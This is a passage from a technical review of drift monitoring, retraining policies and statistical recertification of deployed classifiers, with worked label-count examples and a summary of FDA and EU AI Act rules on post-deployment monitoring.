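| 100 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that RAR would be better overall, but they report that it wasn't. When the retraining cost is low, caution mostly wastes time, and removing the trial stage improved results on 11 of 13 streams. RAR also did worse than simple retraining on streams with corrupted inputs, which its rollback was designed to handle. However, the corruption in those streams lasts to the end, so a model trained on corrupted data suits the remaining cases. In practice someone would eventually repair the fault, and that model would then be wrong. At a cost of 200, RAR ranks ahead of the other three policies in the table, but the differences are not statistically significant.

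The running example is well beyond this range, since $60,000 is the cost of 1,200 wrong decisions. It also has far fewer labels. With RAR's default settings, collecting training cases would take 38 days, the 20% trial 30 days and the full trial 12 days. The operator could shorten the 20% trial to 6 days by running the new model on all 50 checked cases without acting on its output, because the same correct answers can be used to grade both models.

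*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on risk. Its controller uses several signals to estimate whether the shift affects the inputs, the correct answers or one subgroup. It then picks the action with the highest expected gain after costs, subject to a labelling budget and minimum waits between retrainings. Recalibrating costs 0.2 units, rolling back 1.5 and retraining 12. The controller also computes an upper bound on the current error rate from randomly chosen labelled cases. If the bound exceeds the limit, the controller hands cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

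The table shows results on tissue images from a sequence of hospitals. A violation is a time step with an error rate above the 20% limit.

| Policy | Total cost | Violations | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Controller without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

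The bound seems to prevent violations, but the reported costs are hard to interpret. Adapting is supposed to cost one unit per step, yet the total is 58 on a stream where one policy took 210 steps to recover. The published formula for the bound also requires many labels, because it splits the failure probability across all possible sample sizes and all time steps. With 5% errors in the sample, certifying the 20% limit would take about 350 labels. Certifying the 10% limit in the running example would take about 4,100, or 83 days of checks. An operator could still use a bound to restrict the available actions, but choose a tighter one.

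*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) describes a simpler system for a vacuum-pumping process at a steel plant. The system scores the quality of incoming data and automatically retrains the model when the data distribution changes. The paper reports a 12% improvement in performance. Quality scores can keep bad data out of training, but a trigger based only on the distribution will also retrain the model after benign shifts.

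### Alarms or a fixed schedule

Dasari found that retraining on a fixed schedule beat retraining after an alarm in many of 3,933 simulated runs. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the old model stayed in use while its replacement was being trained and deployed. The table shows average accuracy after the shift on artificial data, for a simple linear model that was not updated between retrainings.

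| Policy | Sudden shift | Gradual shift | Recurring shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain at an ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule also did best on average on real network-intrusion and loan data, although each dataset had only three versions of the stream. The choice of policy hardly mattered if the model learned from every new case, but that option doesn't suit a certificate for a fixed model.

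The alarms in this comparison were poorly set. The error threshold was 27%, only about one standard error (3 points over the 200-case window) above the normal error rate of about 23.8%. With short retraining times, the threshold policy retrained an average of 11.7 times before the shift and never after it. Longer retraining times raised its accuracy from 49% to 72% after a sudden shift, because it could not waste its budget as fast. ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its budget under gradual shifts. The shift also always came halfway through the stream, so the schedule always had about half its retrainings left. The results are a good argument against careless thresholds, but weaker evidence about a monitor with a carefully chosen average run length.

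Other evidence favours alarms when the cost of retraining is high. In the comparison by Sadeghian and colleagues, the schedule ranked first when the retraining cost was 1, but fifth of six when it was 200. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that, when labels arrived late, a cautious learned policy did better than a fixed schedule that retrained the same number of times.

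In the running example, a schedule alone would be too slow. If the operator reviews the certificate every nine months, a sudden jump to 10% goes unnoticed for four and a half months on average and causes about 6,850 extra wrong decisions. The CUSUM with a 200-day ARL detects it after about 200 extra wrong decisions. To match that with a schedule, the operator would have to recertify every eight days.

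The scheduled review is still useful because it covers gradual ageing and any shift the monitor missed. The operator should therefore keep the nine-month limit from the back-test and recertify earlier if an alarm and a fresh sample justify it. The interval between reviews also needs to be longer than the time it takes to train and test a replacement. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, so the system skipped every second retraining.

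## Issuing a new certificate

An operator who decides to recertify runs the same exact binomial test as before. The test is harder to run the second time because many of the available cases can't count as evidence, and the error rate may now be so close to the limit that the test needs thousands of labels.

### Which cases may count as evidence

The new certificate covers the cases the classifier receives now, so the evidence must come from after the change point. Including older cases can hide an increase in errors. Suppose the error rate has jumped from 5% to 13%, but the operator dates the change too early, and 60 of the 179 test cases come from before the actual change. The classifier then has about a 4% chance of passing, compared with 0.2% if all the cases came from after the change. Because the estimated date can be off by several days, the simplest precaution is to draw the test cases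 from the days after the alarm, or after the repair if there was one.

The checked cases between the change and the alarm come from the right period, but the operator can't simply reuse them, because they show a high error rate even when the alarm is false. They make the new test too strict for an unchanged classifier, and they can overstate a replacement's improvement over the old model. For example, after a false alarm, the old model may show a 10% error rate on these cases although its true rate is 5%. A new model that is no better, but errs on different cases, would get about 5% of them wrong, and the operator would conclude that retraining had halved the error rate.

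The alarm cases are still useful for training, as are labels from the subgroups that a shift has hurt most, which Dolin and colleagues propose collecting to recalibrate the model. Neither set is a random sample of current cases, so neither can go directly into the certification test. The same applies to any case the operator used to train the new model, set its decision threshold or choose it over another candidate.

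The list of assumptions behind the certificate also needs a new version. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning such contracts and updating them when the model, its training data or its operating conditions change.

### Why the labels run out near the limit

The number of cases needed depends mostly on the gap between the true error rate r and the limit α. If γ is the accepted probability of passing a classifier that is exactly at the limit, the test needs roughly

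n ≈ [z_γ · √(α(1 − α)) + 0.84 · √(r(1 − r))]² / (α − r)²

cases for an 80% chance of passing. Here z_γ comes from the normal distribution and is 1.64 for γ = 5%. The formula gives 183 cases for the running example, close to the exact 179.

The last column of the table is for an operator who certifies fifty groups at once and wants at most a 5% chance of issuing any false certificate, so γ is 0.1% for each group. The figures 179, 450 and 13,407 are from Priye and colleagues, and the others are approximate.

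| True error rate | Cases for one certificate | Days at 50 checks a day | Cases per group, fifty groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 179 | 4 | 450 |
| 6% | 290 | 6 | 740 |
| 7% | 540 | 11 | 1,400 |
| 8% | 1,300 | 26 | 3,200 |
| 9% | 5,300 | 106 | 13,407 |

The gap shrinks from five points to one between the first row and the last. This alone multiplies the number of cases needed by 25, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Fifty groups with an error rate of 9% would need about 670,000 labels in total, or 37 years of checks.

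Recertifying an ageing model therefore takes many cases. In the back-test, the average error rate reached 9.5% in the last quarter of the first year. At that rate, the operator would need about 22,000 cases, more than a year of checks, for an 80% chance of passing, even though the classifier is still within its limit. So the operator should either renew the certificate while the model is young or retrain the model and test the new one.

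Small groups may also have too few checked cases to pass. Even with no errors, a group needs 29 checked cases to pass at the 5% level, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. With fifty groups, each needs 66. The operator also has to allow for random variation in the number of cases from each group. In an example from Priye and colleagues, a group makes up half of all cases, so a sample of 58 contains 29 from this group on average, but at least 29 only 55% of the time.

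Groups with too few labels can be merged until each has enough. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, a planner given the true error rates could certify 16 percentage points more of the traffic by merging groups cleverly than by merging them into units of similar size. With estimated rates, the gain was only half a point, largely because the same labels were used to produce the candidate groupings and to rank them. In a related test, this reuse overestimated the share of traffic that would pass by 34 points on average, compared with 5 points when separate labels were used for ranking. Separate labels raised the average gain to six points, but the typical gain was close to zero. Merging can also produce meaningless groups. When Priye and colleagues allowed merges only within named topics, the certified share fell by 17 to 25 points.

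The other option is to let the classifier decide fewer cases. Suppose its error rate has risen to 9% overall, with 35% on the fifth of cases where it is least confident and 2.5% on the rest. If people take over that fifth, the operator needs about 61 checked cases to certify the remaining 800 decisions a day, instead of 5,300 to certify all 1,000. The operator has to fix the confidence threshold before the test, and the certificate covers only the decisions that the classifier still makes.

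The share of traffic that can be certified depends on the permitted error rate and on the model. Priye and colleagues applied this approach to a language model that calls software tools and is right 83% of the time. They could certify 79% of its calls with a permitted error rate of 20%, but only 17% of them with a rate of 10%.

### Giving old labels new weights

Under label shift, old labels can still support a new certificate. The error rate within each class hasn't changed, so the operator only has to correct the class proportions. If p(y) is the old share of class y and q(y) the new one, each old case gets the weight

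w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

and the weighted error rate on old cases has the same expected value as the plain error rate on new ones. Suppose the 179 certification cases contain 18 from the rare class, with 4 errors, and 161 from the common class, with 5 errors. If the rare class doubles from 10% to 20% of cases, its weight is 2 and that of the common class is 0.89. The weighted error rate is (4 × 2 + 5 × 0.89)/179 = 7.0%, which matches the true rate.

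Weighted errors do not follow the binomial distribution, so an operator who wants to keep the exact test has to discard cases instead of weighting them. Keeping all the rare cases and a random 44% of the common ones matches the new proportions but leaves only about 90 cases. With 90 cases, the classifier can make at most 4 errors and still pass, so if its true error rate is 7%, it passes only 24% of the time.

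The weights also have to be right. If the rare class has grown to 30% of cases but the operator assumes 20%, the estimate stays near 7% while the true rate is 9%.

Reweighting can't correct for a concept shift. When the bank tightens its definition of fraud, the payments stay the same, so every weight computed from the inputs is 1. The weighted error rate therefore stays at the old 5%, although the true rate is now 11%. Reweighting doesn't change the old labels, which were assigned under the old definition, so the bank needs new ones.

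### An experiment with controlled shifts

Priye and colleagues tested both kinds of repair on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. The system has to recognise what the user wants, and it answers only if a confidence score is high enough. Otherwise it passes the request on. The target precision, meaning the share of its answers that are right, was 90%. Coverage is the share of requests it answers.

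They used five trained models with 30 repetitions each, and kept the cases for calibration separate from those for deployment. Across eleven scenarios, fixed in advance, they produced two kinds of shift:

- A label shift, in which more requests are out of scope, meaning that they fit none of the assistant's categories. These made up 6.25% of the original pool and up to 30% in the results below.
- A concept shift, in which a set fraction of confident right answers become errors while the requests stay the same.

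They compared three repairs for the label shift. The first corrected the class proportions exactly, using the true proportions, which were known. The second trained a domain classifier to estimate the correction. The third recalibrated the system on new labels from deployment.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | None | 75.3% | not reported |
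| 30% of requests out of scope | Exact correction | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Estimated correction | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift, severity 5% | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift, severity 10% | New labels | nothing certified | 0% |

The exact correction restored the precision, but the assistant then answered fewer than half of the requests. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the assistant shouldn't answer out-of-scope requests. Another part probably comes from the discarded labels. Raising the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30% means keeping only about one in six in-scope cases, which leaves roughly a fifth of the sample.

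The estimated correction appears to improve coverage but misses the 90% target, so it isn't a valid repair, and an operator who relied on it would have issued a false certificate. This is the more realistic of the two results because nobody knows the true proportions in practice.

The concept shift did more damage. At a severity of 5%, new labels brought precision back above the target but cut coverage by roughly half. At 10%, no repetition produced a certificate for any model, probably because the new errors are among the most confident answers. Raising the confidence threshold normally removes errors, but here about a tenth of the answers above any threshold are wrong, which is already the maximum error rate allowed. Real concept shifts may spread errors more evenly across confidence levels, in which case a higher threshold would help more.

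A repetition that certifies nothing counts as zero in the average coverage but is left out of the average precision. The 51.7% average coverage may therefore combine repetitions in which the system answered many requests with others in which it answered none. The experiment uses only one dataset.

Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that checked two signals at 40 points in time, with labels for 5% of the traffic and a Bonferroni correction for the repeated checks. For a concept shift with a severity of 2.5%, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases. The correction is partly responsible, because it ignores the overlap between successive checks. A CUSUM or an e-detector would probably have done better, but such a small shift is hard for any monitor to detect. Most of the affected answers would have reached users before the operator knew that the certificate was in doubt.

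### An error budget for a series of certificates

A failure probability of 5% applies to a single test. If a classifier is exactly at the 10% limit and is given a new test every quarter, it has about a 46% chance of passing at least once in three years. An operator who issues many certificates therefore needs to limit the failure probability over the whole series.

The simplest budget divides the 5% among the planned tests, as Priye and colleagues divide it among groups. The probability of at least one false certificate is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities, however the tests depend on one another, so five tests at 1% each keep it at or below 5%. Dividing the 5% moderately increases the number of cases needed. At a true error rate of 5%, a test needs 287 cases instead of 179 if the series has five tests, 450 if it has 50, and 600 if it has 500.

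A series without a planned end needs levels that shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay within the budget. With the schedule used earlier for repeated tests, the tenth test has a level of 0.03% and needs between 450 and 600 cases. Alternatively, the operator can set a budget for each year, such as five tests at 1%. A false certificate may then be issued eventually, but on average less than once in 20 years. For a system in long-term use, the yearly budget seems more practical, for the same reason that an average run length suits a long-running monitor.

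Every attempt that could have led to a certificate uses part of the budget, even if it fails. A second attempt is easy to overlook when it looks like a continuation of the first. Suppose the fresh sample of 179 cases contains 14 errors, which is too many to pass. The operator checks another 179 cases and applies the 5% test to all 358, which allows up to 26 errors. A classifier exactly at the limit then passes at one stage or the other about 8% of the time. The operator can avoid this by planning both stages in advance and testing each at the 2.5% level.

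Priye and colleagues point out that the shares can be unequal, as long as their total stays within the budget and the operator fixes them beforehand. When they gave more of the budget to groups that were close to passing, the certified share of traffic rose by 3.8 points on average when the error rates were known. When the rates were estimated, it rose by 1.1 points on average and improved in 68% of cases. An operator could similarly split the budget over time, reserving 3% for the scheduled yearly review and 2% for tests after alarms.

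### Resetting the monitor's baseline

A new model needs a new baseline, because the old one describes a classifier that is no longer in use. But each reset can build part of a decline into the new baseline, as in the earlier example of quarterly resets. It's therefore sensible to reset the baseline only when issuing a new certificate, not after each alarm that turns out to be benign, and to keep the second monitor, with its fixed limit of 10%, running throughout.

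Estimating the new baseline from the alarm cases would make it too high and hide a later rise in the error rate. The sample that passed the test is also a poor source, because it tends to make the baseline too low. For example, a classifier with a true error rate of 8% passes the 179-case test about 22% of the time, and when it passes, its average error rate in the sample is 5.4%. A CUSUM with this baseline would soon raise an alarm, even though nothing had changed since certification.

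A better source for the baseline is the random checks from the first 38 days after the new certificate, which are enough to reach the half-point standard error calculated earlier. The fixed-limit monitor provides protection during this time. If the error rate rises then, the operator should investigate before accepting any baseline.

A decline can also continue across certificates. Suppose four successive models have error rates of 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%. Each is within the limit and can get a valid certificate, and each monitor starts from its own model's baseline, so none raises an alarm. But the number of cases needed for the next certificate grows from 179 to about 1,300. To notice the trend early, the operator can keep the first certified model and run it on every new test sample. If it does as well as the latest model on the same cases, the cases have become harder, but if it does better,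 retraining has made the classifier worse.

### What official rules require

#### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer of a medical device in the United States normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to the device. In December 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). If the FDA has already authorised a plan that describes a change, the manufacturer can make that change without a new application. The device must be safe and effective even without the change.

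The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. An earlier edition covers both manual updates and models that keep learning automatically, and recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The guidance isn't legally binding.

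The statute also keeps the baseline for clearing new devices from shifting. Manufacturers get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that earlier device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before the changes. A series of small planned changes therefore can't gradually lower the standard for the next device. The rule applies to the clearance of new devices, not to how a manufacturer sets a monitor's baseline.

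The statute allows the FDA to require performance requirements and a notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. It doesn't specify an error rate, average run length or statistical test that would trigger retraining. The manufacturer has to propose these, and the FDA reviews them. If the classifier in the running example were a medical device, the manufacturer could commit in its plan to retrain the model if it failed a fresh test after an alarm, and to release the new model only if it passed on 287 new cases. Such planning still seems rare. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools for healthcare had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

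#### Monitoring and modification under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including many used in lending, employment and medicine, to monitor those systems after sale. According to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, they must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can judge whether it still complies with the Act. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

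The Act treats changes to the system separately. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the current text, gives the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23). It is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Retraining by a method already described in the first assessment would therefore normally not count, but unplanned retraining after an alarm might.

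On a plain reading, a distribution shift alone is not a substantial modification, because the system stays the same. When the bank changes its definition of fraud, the error rate can pass 10% without any change to the classifier, and the provider has to discover the problem through its monitoring. Under Article 3(25), the purpose of that monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, but the definition includes no threshold for that need. The provider therefore chooses the error limit, false-alarm rate and sample size.

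A European Commission template for monitoring plans may narrow this gap. The original Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, required the Commission to adopt one by 2 February 2026. Under the amended Act, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.

The amendments, which the law firm Cooley says entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the trade federation Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

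#### European aviation

Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in aircraft. Under Article 2(2), only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in products covered by certain sector laws, including civil aviation law, and Article 72 is not among them. Requirements for these systems come instead through the EU's aviation regulation, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amended, and through guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

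An aircraft manufacturer therefore can't take a recertification trigger from the AI Act's monitoring rules, and would have to justify its own to the aviation authority. The technical basis for justifying one is still incomplete. Zheng and colleagues' research agenda, which covers drones and autonomous vehicles, lists certification over a system's whole lifecycle as an open problem.
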